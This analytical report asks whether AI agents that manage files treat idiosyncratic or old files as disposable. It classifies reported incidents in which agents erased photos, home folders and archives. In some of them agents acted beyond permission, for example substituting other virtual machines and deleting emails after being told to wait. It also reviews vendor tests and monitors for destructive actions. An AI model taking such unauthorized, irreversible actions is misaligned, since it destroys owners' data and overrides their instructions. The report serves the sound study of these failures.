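# Why AI agents may treat personal, unusual and old files as disposable

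## How an agent decides what happens to a file

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as commands that read, move and delete files. The model produces only text. A program called the harness picks out any text formatted as a command, runs it on the computer and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as a loop that may run hundreds of times before a task ends. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are well-known harnesses. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, explains that the model inside it is Claude.

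Programmers were the first to run such agents on their own machines. In January 2026 Anthropic launched Cowork, which has much the same abilities as Claude Code. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Cowork is meant for people who do not program. Anthropic's tutorial for new users, *Cowork, a research preview*, suggests requests such as "Organize my Downloads folder" and "Find identical photos and screenshots I can delete."

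Agents now work in folders that no programmer organized, and some have deleted things people wanted to keep, including family photographs and whole home folders. One possible explanation is that models learned what files look like mostly from orderly software projects, so they treat files that don't fit that pattern as clutter. There are other hypotheses, and deciding between them requires some knowledge of how a request leads to a missing file.

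### A folder to clean up

Take an invented home folder with seven items in it. Its owner gives an agent access and types "clean up this folder".

| Item | What the name suggests | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| `node_modules` | Other people's code, downloaded for a programming project | Exactly that. One command downloads it again |
| `notes.bak` | An editor's automatic backup of a file called "notes" | Three years of notes. The owner renamed the file by hand, and there is no other copy |
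| `letters97`, with files such as `MARGARET.SAM` | Debris from some old program | Letters from 1997, in the format of Ami Pro, a word processor long off the market |
| `100CANON`, with `IMG_0412.JPG` and several hundred more | A memory card that someone copied over and forgot | The only copies of a family's photographs |
| `taxes_old_FINAL2.xlsx` | A draft that a later version replaced | The version the owner sent to the tax office |
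| `untitled folder` | A leftover | A leftover, and empty |
| `jan.sh` | Somebody's abandoned experiment | A script that the computer's scheduler starts every January to produce a choir's invoices |

An agent that deleted only `node_modules` and the empty folder would have done a decent job, though `node_modules` is safe to delete only if the project's list of required packages still exists and the packages are still available. The other five look about as disposable, but they aren't. They are idiosyncratic files, meaning that their name, format, location or purpose follows the owner's habits rather than a common convention. The letters are also legacy material, which means old files, code or systems that somebody still keeps, whether or not anyone uses them.

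### From the request to the command

An agent would naturally start by listing the folder. A detailed listing gives each file's name, size and date of last change, but not who made it, whether a copy exists elsewhere, or what the owner would do without it. The scheduler entry that starts `jan.sh` is stored outside the folder, so an agent would find it only by looking elsewhere.

Agents rely heavily on names when they look through files. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, found that listing and searching files took about 43% of agents' turns, averaged over several benchmarks. They then gave agents the same questions about the same documents and changed only how the documents were named and arranged in folders. The agents needed 3 to 6 search turns on average when the files had descriptive names in a single folder, and 7 to 16 when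 they had random names in a tree ten folders deep. The agents had nothing to delete, so the experiment didn't measure how well they judge a file's worth. It does show that they have to search more when names and locations carry no meaning for them, and a name like `IMG_0412.JPG` is close to random.

Next the agent opens some files, or none. Opening `notes.bak` takes one command and gives readable text. The letters are harder to read because, without a converter, the agent gets scraps of prose among formatting codes. The agent would have to view several hundred images to examine the photographs, and even then it could not tell from the pixels that no other copies exist. The spreadsheet opens easily, but its figures may look the same whether or not the owner ever filed them.

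Looking at a file also adds to the cost of a session, because the model takes in the whole session so far at every step. Park and colleagues calculate that a simple search late in a session of 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) can cost as much as feeding in 10,000 new tokens. The agents in their study kept no memory of the collection between sessions, and 42% of directory listings repeated one that an earlier or parallel session had already made. An agent that worked out what `notes.bak` was last month may therefore have to start again from the name.

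At some point in these steps the agent forms a view of each file, or of the folder as a whole. That view starts from the prior, which is what the model expects of a file before examining it. If the agent opens no files, it can judge them only by the prior and the listing.

The agent then chooses a command. It could clean up without deleting anything, by sorting the seven items into subfolders or moving the doubtful ones aside. It could also issue `rm -rf notes.bak letters97`, and the harness may or may not ask the owner first. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code's tools for finding, searching and opening files run without permission inside the working folder, while most shell commands require it. On several plans, however, sessions now start in a mode where an automatic classifier answers most of these prompts instead of the user. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*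 explains that Cowork asks before it permanently deletes files, but that this protection does not cover "computer use", in which the agent clicks and types on the screen directly. Even when a prompt appears, an owner who has forgotten what is in `letters97` has little to judge it by, because they see only the name that the agent saw.

### Why the file is not in the Trash

People who delete a file by hand can usually recover it. On a Mac, the Finder moves the file to a hidden folder called `.Trash`, where it stays until the user empties the Trash (Scripting OS X, *Terminal Primer*, 2017). Ubuntu, a version of Linux, works the same way and can put the item back where it was, according to Ubuntu's *Delete files and folders*. Ramendik, Faure and colleagues (2014), who wrote the common specification for Trash folders on Linux desktops, distinguish two operations, both of which people call deleting.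 "Trashing" moves a file into the Trash folder and records its original location and the date, while "erasing" removes it from the file system and frees the space. They write that users "do not expect that anything they delete is permanently gone."

That expectation holds for the file manager, the program with windows and icons, but not for the shell, the text interface in which a user or an agent types commands. Agents do most of their deleting in the shell. Zhong and colleagues compared the built-in file tools of six widely used harnesses. All six have tools for reading and changing files, but only Cursor's list includes a tool for deleting them. Agents fall back on the shell for anything their built-in tools don't cover, and the standard shell command for deletion is `rm`.

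The command `rm` erases files. With the option `-r` it erases a folder and everything below it, and with `-f` it never asks for confirmation. GNU's *rm*, the manual page for the most common Linux version, warns people who want their data gone for certain that the contents of a removed file can usually still be recovered. But recovery takes special software and luck, because the computer may reuse the freed space at any time. An owner who notices in March that the January script is missing should probably follow Ramendik and colleagues, who treat an erased file as generally beyond recovery. Agents could instead use shell commands that move files to the Trash, one of which comes with recent versions of macOS, but `rm` is the usual way to delete files.

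Programmers can also recover files through version control, software that records the successive states of a project. In Git, the dominant system, a user chooses which files to include and then makes a "commit", a snapshot of those files that the user can return to later. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* defines tracked files as those in the last snapshot or newly marked for the next one, and everything else in the project folder as untracked. Committed work "can almost always be recovered", according to Git's *Undoing Things*, but work that was never committed is probably gone for good if it is lost. Kansas State University's *Staging and Committing*, a textbook chapter, likewise warns students that they cannot restore a deleted untracked file, because the repository has no saved version.

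A tracked file is only partly safe, because edits made since the last commit exist only in the file itself. The `git rm` command won't delete a file with uncommitted changes unless the user forces it, but plain `rm` deletes it without checking for them.

Projects also exclude some files from Git. A file called `.gitignore` lists patterns for Git to ignore, typically covering logs, the output of build programs and the temporary files of text editors. A Git guide from Packt includes editors' backup files among the things a programmer may never want to track. By that convention, `notes.bak` would go unrecorded. This is sensible in most projects because the original sits next to the backup. Here there is no original, so if Git has not recorded `notes.bak`, deleting it would lose its contents permanently.

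Few people keep their home folder under version control, so all seven items in the example are effectively untracked. If the agent erases one, the owner needs an earlier backup to restore it. When Anthropic launched Cowork, it warned of "potentially destructive actions" and recommended separate backups, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about Anthropic Claude Cowork*.

### The hypothesis in a form that can fail

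"Agents don't respect personal files" is too loose to test. A sharper version is this: with the evidence about usefulness held equal, an agent deletes unusual, old or personal files more often than conventional ones. In symbols, where *e* is everything the agent can find out about whether a file is needed:

P(delete | *e*, idiosyncratic) > P(delete | *e*, conventional)

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a prior could produce such a gap. Suppose an agent starts with even odds that a conventionally named file is disposable, and odds of nine to one that an unusually named file is. It then finds the same clue for both files, say a recent date, which is three times as likely for a file that somebody needs as for one that nobody needs. The clue divides both odds by three, so the conventionally named file is now 25% likely to be disposable and the unusually named file 75%. An agent that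 deletes whatever is probably disposable will keep the first and delete the second. A language model does not work through this sum explicitly, but the hypothesis is that it behaves roughly as if it did.

The main difficulty in holding the evidence equal is that the ending `.bak` is itself evidence, since files with that ending often do have an original elsewhere. An agent that deletes more `.bak` files than `.md` files (a common format for notes) may just be reasoning well about a typical computer. A fair test would put the same notes, with the same date and size, into two otherwise identical folders, as `notes.md` in one and `notes.bak` in the other, and let the agent establish in both that no second copy exists. The ending would then add little evidence about whether the file is safe to delete. If the agent still deletes `notes.bak` more often over many runs, something other than the evidence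 is influencing its decisions. If it deletes both files at the same rate, and also deletes letters in an obsolete format at the same rate as letters in a current one, the hypothesis is wrong.

Raw counts of deletions cannot show whether agents treat personal, unusual and old files as disposable. Agents presumably delete many `node_modules` folders, which are highly conventional, and they are right to. Tests on a bare machine cannot show it either, because there are no old letters on it for an agent to misjudge. *MyPCBench* (2026), a set of tasks for agents on personal computers, notes that most existing benchmarks run on empty desktops with hardly any user data.

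### Three kinds of deletion

There are three ways an agent can end up deleting something it should have kept, and it is hard to tell from the loss alone which one happened.

In a **wrong-target deletion**, the command hits something the agent did not mean to delete. Zhong and colleagues mention an agent that tried to remove a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the shell reads `~` as shorthand for that folder. Links between folders can have a similar effect, as in the case reported in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. In both cases the agent had formed no opinion of the lost files, so it would have deleted a tidy software project in the same way.

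In an **unexamined deletion**, the agent deletes files as part of a larger batch without having looked at them. Our agent might run `rm -rf` on everything in the home folder to give the owner a fresh start, or delete every file ending in `.bak` without first listing them. The command does what the agent intended, and deletes the letters or the notes along with everything else.

A **value misjudgement** is a deletion in which the agent considered the file and wrongly concluded that it was not needed. An agent can consider a file without opening it. For example, it might see `taxes_old_FINAL2.xlsx` in a listing, assume from the word "old" that the spreadsheet is a superseded draft, and delete it.

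Value misjudgements are the only direct evidence for the hypothesis, because in the other cases the deletion doesn't result from a belief about what the particular file is worth. A single misjudgement is still weak evidence, since the same agent might be just as quick to delete conventional files that somebody needs. It would then be a poor judge of files in general, with no special bias against unusual ones.

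When an agent deletes a file without looking at it, the cause is harder to identify. The agent may expect nothing of value in a folder called `letters97`, in which case its prior has already affected what it chooses to inspect. But it may also skip the check because checking takes extra turns, because the request was broad, or because a file in an obsolete format is awkward to read. Comparing what agents inspect before they delete would help distinguish these causes. If an agent checks the contents of a conventional source-code folder before removing it, but removes `letters97` unseen although listing it would have been just as easy, it is reasonable to suspect a prior against the unusual. If it checks neither folder, it deleted the letters because of a general habit of not looking.

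## What the reported deletions show

Most public accounts of agents deleting files come from the people who lost the files, usually in a post with a screenshot. This section describes nine incidents in enough detail to attempt a classification. In six of them, the agent probably didn't mean to delete the files that were lost. None of the nine is a clear case of an agent misjudging a file's value, so none directly supports the hypothesis.

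### Commands that hit the wrong files

In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete temporary Office files, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. The agent deleted a folder of more than 15,000 photographs taken over fifteen years. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes the agent's explanation that its script "ran rm -rf on what it thought was a separate empty folder". The photographs weren't in the Trash, and neither Time Machine, Apple's backup program, nor disk-recovery software brought them back. Apple's support staff pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days, which he used to recover the photographs.

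If the agent's explanation is right, it deleted the wrong target. The folder was called "photos", a very conventional name, so the case is a poor example of a bias against unusual files.

In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, had deleted their files or data. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, collected three reports. Matt Shumer, an investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac, and his screenshot showed an `rm -rf` command. Joey Kudish said the agent finished its task correctly and then started a clean-up he hadn't requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent (a second agent that handles part of the job), which began deleting files from his home folder, but Kudish had backups. Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a live database when the agent ran tests that clear the tables they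 run on.

OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" of deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of its Codex team, explained on July 16 that the deletions most often happened when users had given the agent full access to the computer, without a sandbox to confine its commands or an automatic review of risky actions (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to change `$HOME` to point to a temporary directory, and then deleted `$HOME` itself by mistake.

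`$HOME` is a variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and many programs use it to find their settings. A programmer can test a program without disturbing the real settings by pointing `$HOME` at a temporary folder and deleting that folder afterwards. Sottiaux did not explain what went wrong when the model tried this. The change may have applied only to the command in which the model made it, in which case a later `rm -rf "$HOME"` would delete the real home folder. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* attributes the loss of nearly a whole Mac to the `$HOME` error, which matches Shumer's report. These were also wrong-target deletions, since the model meant to remove a folder it had set up itself.

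The Mythic Society, in Bengaluru, lost heritage records that included the only photographs of particular sites. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, the director of the society's digital conservation project asked Claude Code to clear an application's cache on July 19, 2026. The agent wrote a command to find the cache folders and run `rm -rf "$1"/*` on each, where `$1` stands for the folder's path. Because of a quoting error, the shell filled in `$1` too early, while it was still empty. The command became `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything in the file system, including in this case the attached Windows drives.

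The agent noticed that files were disappearing and tried to stop the command, but an automatic safety classifier twice blocked it from doing so. The director shut the system down by hand after about four minutes. By then the society had lost roughly 15% of its archive. Recovery programs could list the file names but found only zeros in place of their contents. The lost records were old and some were irreplaceable, but this was another wrong-target deletion, because the agent had meant to delete only the cache.

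In August 2026 a developer on Reddit described asking Claude Opus 5 for a backup. The agent deleted the developer's profile folder, which contains a user's documents and settings, with `rm -rf` and then replied, "Sorry, typo." Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* explains the probable mix-up. The agent was working on Windows through a Unix-style shell, which writes `C:\Users\` as `/c/Users/`. It expected the first form and took the second for a place where it had put the backup by mistake.

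This case comes closest to the hypothesis in one respect, because something looked unfamiliar to the agent and the agent concluded that it could be deleted. But the unfamiliar part was the way the shell wrote the path, not the folder, which is in the same standard place on every Windows computer. The agent also thought it was deleting its own backup, so this was another deletion of the wrong target.

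In September 2026, an AI agent deleted about 48,000 files during repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data. SC Media UK traces the deletion to the rebuilding of a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to other locations. The agent treated the junctions as real folders and followed them from the test environment into the live files. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had told the agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original," and that the deletion took 103 seconds. The deletion also destroyed the project's local Git history, so version control could not help recover the files.

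### Deletions without permission

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes a different sort of case, which occurred during the company's internal use of the model. A user had authorized the agent to delete three named virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a larger one. When the agent couldn't find those names in the group of machines where it looked, it picked three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and force-removed their worktrees, the folders in which people were working on code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

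This looks like an unexamined deletion. It isn't a wrong-target deletion under the definition used here, because the command hit the machines the agent had chosen, even though they were the wrong ones for the user. Git normally refuses to remove a worktree that has uncommitted changes or untracked files, and forcing the removal overrides that protection. Checking the worktrees first would have shown whether they contained uncommitted work, but the agent could only say afterwards that work might have been lost.

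OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish a task, combined with "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". That would explain the substitution even if the agent had no belief about what the lost work was worth, and it would also explain the unrequested clean-up in Kudish's case.

Eagerness is a weaker explanation for what happened after Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an inbox to an agent called OpenClaw in February 2026. Yue asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." TechBriefly (2026) reported that the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox but deleted more than 200 emails from the real one. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only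 an attempt to delete emails, so the accounts differ on whether any were deleted.

According to Yue, the agent lost the instruction to wait during context compaction. When a session grows longer than the model can take in at once, the harness replaces the earlier part with a shorter version, which apparently left the instruction out. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files.

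The agent reportedly used age to choose which emails to delete. If so, this is the only incident in which being old counted directly against an item. But age is reasonable evidence about email, since most messages matter less after a month, and Yue had asked for suggestions on what to delete. She complained that the agent acted without approval, and she might have agreed with most of its choices. A cut-off date also selects emails without anyone reading them, so I would tentatively class this as an unexamined deletion.

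### Files wrongly called duplicate, junk or unused

When an agent misjudges a file's value, there should be a recognizable trace, such as the agent describing the file as stale, duplicate or unused when somebody needed it. The nearest example is *Agent deleting files*, a March 2025 post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor. It includes an incident report in which the agent lists, among its errors, that it "incorrectly identified files as duplicates" without checking their contents.

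Further down the same post, the user gives a different account, in which there really were two copies of an `app` folder, one of them a backup. The user asked the agent to make sure that the main copy was up to date so that the other could be deleted. The agent then proposed a deletion command, the user clicked to run it, and it removed both copies. Recovery software costing $140 restored some of the files. On this account, the agent correctly identified the duplicate but misjudged what the command would delete, so this was a wrong-target deletion. This version is probably more accurate, because the user watched the deletion happen and had no reason to flatter the agent.

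Judging by the type of file, the best candidate for a case of an agent treating old, personal files as disposable is the loss that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reported in November 2026. Baude asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) relays the agent's message that it had accidentally deleted "Fall 2026 FINAL syllabus .doc" and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. Baude restored everything through Dropbox.

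Those are personal files with homemade names, and some were three years old. But the syllabus was current, so age alone can't explain the choice. The agent deleted only top-level files, which would fit a command that deleted everything matching a pattern in one folder, perhaps to clear away working copies it had made there, though this is a guess. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent blamed its own "carelessness", which is compatible with all three kinds of deletion.

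Two other sources give weaker evidence. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a forum thread, one user lost a small folder outside the project after asking the agent to clean up "generated/runtime junk". The agent may have judged the folder to be junk or strayed outside the project by mistake. *The Disasters Are Real*, a personal blog post, lists seven recurring failures, the first of which is agents deciding that files are "unused" and deleting them unasked. The post draws on reported incidents and personal experience, so the pattern may well be real, but the description is too general to show whether unusual files are deleted more often than others.

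### The tally

| Incident | Request | What the agent apparently took the target for | Loss and recovery | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor duplicates, March 2025 | Update one of two copies so the other could go | The spare copy | Both copies; partial recovery | Probably wrong-target |
| Family photographs, February 2026 | Organize a desktop | An empty folder | Fifteen years of photographs; recovered through iCloud | Wrong-target |
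| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | Suggest emails to delete | Emails to clear out | More than 200 emails by one account; recovery unknown | Probably unexamined |
| GPT-5.6 Sol home folders, July 2026 | Coding tasks | A temporary folder | Home folders; at least one user had backups | Wrong-target |
| OpenAI virtual machines, July 2026 | Delete three named machines | Substitutes for those machines | Possibly uncommitted work; recovery unknown | Probably unexamined |
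| Mythic Society, July 2026 | Clear a cache | The cache | About 15% of an archive; no recovery | Wrong-target |
| Opus 5 profile, August 2026 | Make a backup | Its own misplaced backup | A profile folder; recovery unknown | Wrong-target |
| Windows junctions, September 2026 | Rebuild a testing environment | Part of the test environment | About 48,000 files and the Git history; history unrecoverable | Wrong-target |
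| Baude's law notes, November 2026 | Update page numbers | Unknown | A syllabus and a year of notes; recovered through Dropbox | Unclear |

Most further reports belong to the wrong-target group. In August 2026 Sebastien Guillemot lost a 700 GB home folder while an agent was testing a script meant to tidy up temporary files safely. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a collision between variables. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe describes an agent that set out to delete one conflicting folder and removed the whole web application around it. The wider range of cases therefore doesn't make the hypothesis more convincing, and the most dramatic losses, including the family photographs, give it almost no support.

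The incidents suggest another explanation, that many of these agents mistook the owner's files for their own leftovers. They meant to remove a temporary folder, a misplaced backup or a test copy, all of which are safe to delete if the agent has identified them correctly. An agent could make this mistake even if it judged the value of photographs sensibly.

### Whether a check would have helped

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a mistaken path does much more harm when the agent deletes files without first checking what is there. An agent that expected people's folders to contain valuable things would look before deleting and would catch many of its own errors.

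In several of the incidents, a simple check could have revealed the mistake. Listing the "photos" folder would have shown thousands of images. The agent could also have avoided that deletion without a separate check by using the standard command `rmdir`, which removes a folder only if it is empty. Using `rm -rf` on a folder believed to be empty gives up that protection with no benefit. Listing the supposed backup in the Opus 5 case would probably have revealed the developer's own files, and printing the value of `$HOME` would have revealed the real home folder.

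Adversa AI, a security company, describes a case in which an agent lost a user's files without issuing a deletion command. The user asked Google's Gemini CLI to reorganize a folder. The agent failed to create a new folder but read the result as a success and tried to move the files there. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each file overwrote the one before, and only one survived. The agent never listed the destination, which would have exposed the problem.

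Looking at the contents would have helped the Mythic Society less. The agent could have inspected every cache folder and found only cache, because the error was in how the shell read the command. It needed to print the finished command before running it. With the Windows junctions, a listing might have shown ordinary project files on both sides of the link, so the agent needed to check whether the folder was a link.

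Missing checks made some of these losses possible, but they support the hypothesis only if agents check less when files are unusual, old or personal. The unchecked targets included a folder called "photos", a home folder and a Windows profile, all with standard names or in standard places, and their contents ranged from family pictures to source code. This suggests that the agents generally fail to check, whatever the files are. The same agents might have taken more care with a folder called `src`, the usual name for source code, but none of the reports includes such a comparison.

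### How far to trust the record

Nearly all of these accounts are self-reports. The AI Incident Database's entry for the family photographs, *Incident 1441*, uses the word "allegedly" and relies on a single news report, which relies on Davidov's posts. SC Media UK took the story of the 48,000 files from TechRadar, and Cross notes that nobody has independently verified it. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* is an entry in an official incident monitor, but an AI wrote its summary from press articles. Several articles about one incident may therefore all depend on one person's account. That person can also be wrong about the cause. One developer who blamed Claude Code for repeatedly wiping uncommitted work later traced the problem to a tool of their own.

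The agents' explanations call for even more caution, and the classification above relies heavily on them. A model asked why it deleted something writes a plausible answer from the session record and the user's question. That record usually contains the command and its output, so the agent can often report reliably what it ran, but its account of what it "thought" may be a reconstruction. Agents also tend to confess when users are upset, and the long list of failings in the Cursor post includes an error that the user's own account contradicts.

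OpenAI's virtual-machine case is better supported, because the company's monitor had access to the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. But the published summary is a few sentences long and doesn't explain why the agent chose those three machines. Sottiaux's account of the `$HOME` deletions also draws on an internal investigation, though OpenAI has an interest in how people understand its product's failures.

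There is also no public count of clean-ups that ended well. Nobody can therefore calculate from these reports how often clean-ups go wrong, or whether they go wrong more often with unusual files than with conventional ones.

The most serious gap concerns value misjudgements, because their victims may never notice the loss. People notice a missing home folder within minutes, but they may not miss a deleted `notes.bak` for a year, and may then assume that they lost it themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents make 100 value misjudgements for every home folder they wipe, and that owners publicly report one misjudgement in a thousand but one wiped home folder in five. The record would then contain twice as many wiped home folders as misjudgements, although misjudgements were a hundred times as common. The small number of reported misjudgements is therefore only weak evidence that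 agents rarely make them.

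## What tests of destructive behaviour measure

Developers know how many times they ran each test on their own models, so their evaluations, unlike incident reports, can show roughly how often a model does damage that nobody authorized. The evaluations show much less about which files a model treats as disposable, because the published tests don't compare different kinds of file.

### Anthropic's two tests

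Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes two tests of reckless behaviour. Anthropic had seen such behaviour in its own offices. When someone asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped every user's jobs, according to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the card.

One test simulates work on production systems, the live systems that other people depend on. The model takes over partway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects. Time is short and no human is available to answer questions, which puts pressure on the model to take destructive actions without permission. A second model makes up the output of each command, so no real computer is involved.

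A model can fail this test by taking a destructive action or by being "ineffective", meaning it refuses or gives up without properly looking for a safe solution. Without the second criterion, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 0.3% of runs and was ineffective in another 0.5%.

*Section 4a* takes its figures for earlier models from the card's chart, which gives 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures combine both failures, so the comparable figure for Mythos Preview is 0.8%. (The summary once calls 0.8% the rate of destructive actions alone, which contradicts Anthropic's breakdown.) The improvement is large, but part of it may come from models giving up less often, and the totals don't show how much.

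For the other test, Anthropic found sessions in its internal use of Claude Code where a model had deleted files, forced Git operations or killed running jobs without explicit permission. It cut each session just before the destructive act and had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each produce one next action. Another language model then judged whether that action was destructive. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 regardless of which model's sessions Anthropic used, but the size of its lead depended heavily on that choice.

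A made-up example shows why it matters which model's failures a test starts from. Suppose models A and B face the same 1,000 decisions. A acts destructively half the time on ten of them and 1% of the time on the other 990. B has the same rates, but its ten high-risk decisions are different ones. Over all 1,000 decisions, A commits about 15 destructive acts, five of them on its high-risk decisions. If the test cuts the sessions at those 15 points and lets both models choose again, A will act destructively about 17% of the time and B only about 1%. Starting from B's failures would reverse the result, although neither model is safer than the other.

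Asking one model to continue another's work is also a problem because the session contains plans and commands that the new model might never have produced. The new model may either detect a mistake in them or carry on as if the plan were its own. Anthropic used sessions from both models to allow for this. Mythos Preview did better even on sessions where a Mythos model had originally failed, so its lead is probably not due only to how the sessions were chosen. But those sessions came from several versions of Mythos Preview, and some of the failures may have come from versions that behaved worse than the final one.

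Both models chose a destructive action less than half the time, even at points where one had already occurred. Anthropic included only sessions that had gone wrong, so these rates are not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would see such actions.

Anthropic also checked whether models admit to destructive acts. In its automated behavioural audit, a large set of simulated scenarios, it found no cases in which the final Mythos Preview failed to fully disclose a destructive action. Disclosure is useful to an owner who can still restore a backup. It helps less when the agent has misjudged a file's value, because an agent that wrongly thinks `notes.bak` is redundant can honestly report that it removed a redundant backup.

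### OpenAI's severity levels

In July 2026 OpenAI used a similar method to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It took partial sessions from its internal use of GPT-5.5 and a near-final version of Sol, and had both models continue each one. A monitoring model then graded the continuations for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4.

The comparison focuses on level 3 behaviour, which "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring systems and uploading credentials to unapproved services. Level 4 behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not observed any in Sol.

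Sol took level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low and suspects that part of the increase comes from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, where a model spends the most effort on a problem. Level 3 covers several kinds of misconduct, so the increase doesn't show that Sol deletes more. However, Sol also did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 in a separate test of preserving users' edits.

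Continuing an old session is difficult because the agent's commands would have changed the computer. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the results of the commands, with access to the code as it stood at the time. A copy of Sol that tried to tell the original session from the simulated one mistook the simulation for the original 42% of the time. The rate for a perfect simulation would be 50%, so this one was fairly convincing.

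Part of the increase may be due to easier detection. OpenAI bases its judgements on the model's written reasoning, and in another set of tests it found that Sol describes planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 does. OpenAI notes that this makes destructive behaviour easier to observe but doesn't necessarily mean it is more frequent. The same could be true of some level-3 actions.

### Newer models

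None of these results should be treated as a current score, because newer models have since come out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more models in November. OpenAI now has the GPT-6 family.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as "much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions". It adds that Anthropic's alignment tests now include longer tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. This is encouraging, but "much less likely" is not a rate, and the recent models are not the ones in the April comparison.

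New models have not always behaved better than earlier ones. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on alignment tests overall and sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Claude Opus 5, though less tendency to ignore explicit constraints than in previous models. The 0.3% from April therefore can't safely be treated as an upper limit for later models.

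A lower rate also doesn't guarantee fewer lost files. Mythos Preview had a lower rate of reckless tool use than earlier models, yet Anthropic recorded more incidents with it. The company attributes the increase mainly to wider use of the model and partly to worse behaviour in early versions.

### Why a low score says little about old letters

These tests vary the model and the situation it faces, but they don't keep the situation fixed and change only how old, unusual or personal a file is. A model could score 0.3% in simulated production and still delete a third of the `.bak` files in people's home folders.

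These tests could also miss cases where an agent misjudges a file's value, because of how they define failure. Anthropic's tests check for destructive acts that go beyond what the user authorized. An owner who types "clean up this folder" has arguably authorized some deletion, so an agent that erases `notes.bak` may have stayed within its instructions even though it made a bad choice.

OpenAI's definition of level 3 fits this case better, because it depends on what the user would object to. But the monitor has to infer from the session whether the user would object. If the agent writes that `notes.bak` is an automatic backup and nothing in the session contradicts this, the monitor has no basis for rejecting the claim. The monitor is also a language model, and may well share the agent's prior about such files.

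Simulation also makes this hypothesis harder to test, because a model that invents the contents of a home folder will presumably invent what models expect to find there. The test would then leave out the unexpected files that might cause trouble. OpenAI's simulator was less exposed to this problem because it worked from real code, but an agent's expectations should be most accurate for a company's code.

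### An experiment with matched files

A direct test would compare `notes.md` with `notes.bak`, and would also compare files that differ in whole name, age, format or personal content. The table lists one possible set of pairs.

| Feature | Conventional version | Unusual version | Kept the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `choir-invoices.txt` | `CHOIR invoyces!!.txt` | The text, and how much the name reveals about it |
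| Age | Created last year | Created in 1997 | The date the owner last opened it |
| Format | A current word-processor format | Ami Pro | The text, and a converter that opens either file with one command |
| Personal content | A letter to a supplier | A letter to a sister | The length, the date and signs of recent use |

The two versions of the name are chosen to be equally informative. If the unusual file were called `x7.txt`, an agent might delete it more often only because the name is uninformative. As with the notes, the agent must be able to confirm that the file has no copy elsewhere, whichever name it has.

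Each run would start with a fresh copy of a real folder on a disposable machine. The folder would contain one of the two versions of the test file, chosen at random, so the agent couldn't compare them and guess the purpose of the experiment. It would also contain ordinary files and some true junk, such as `node_modules` and an empty folder. The request would always be "Clean up this folder."

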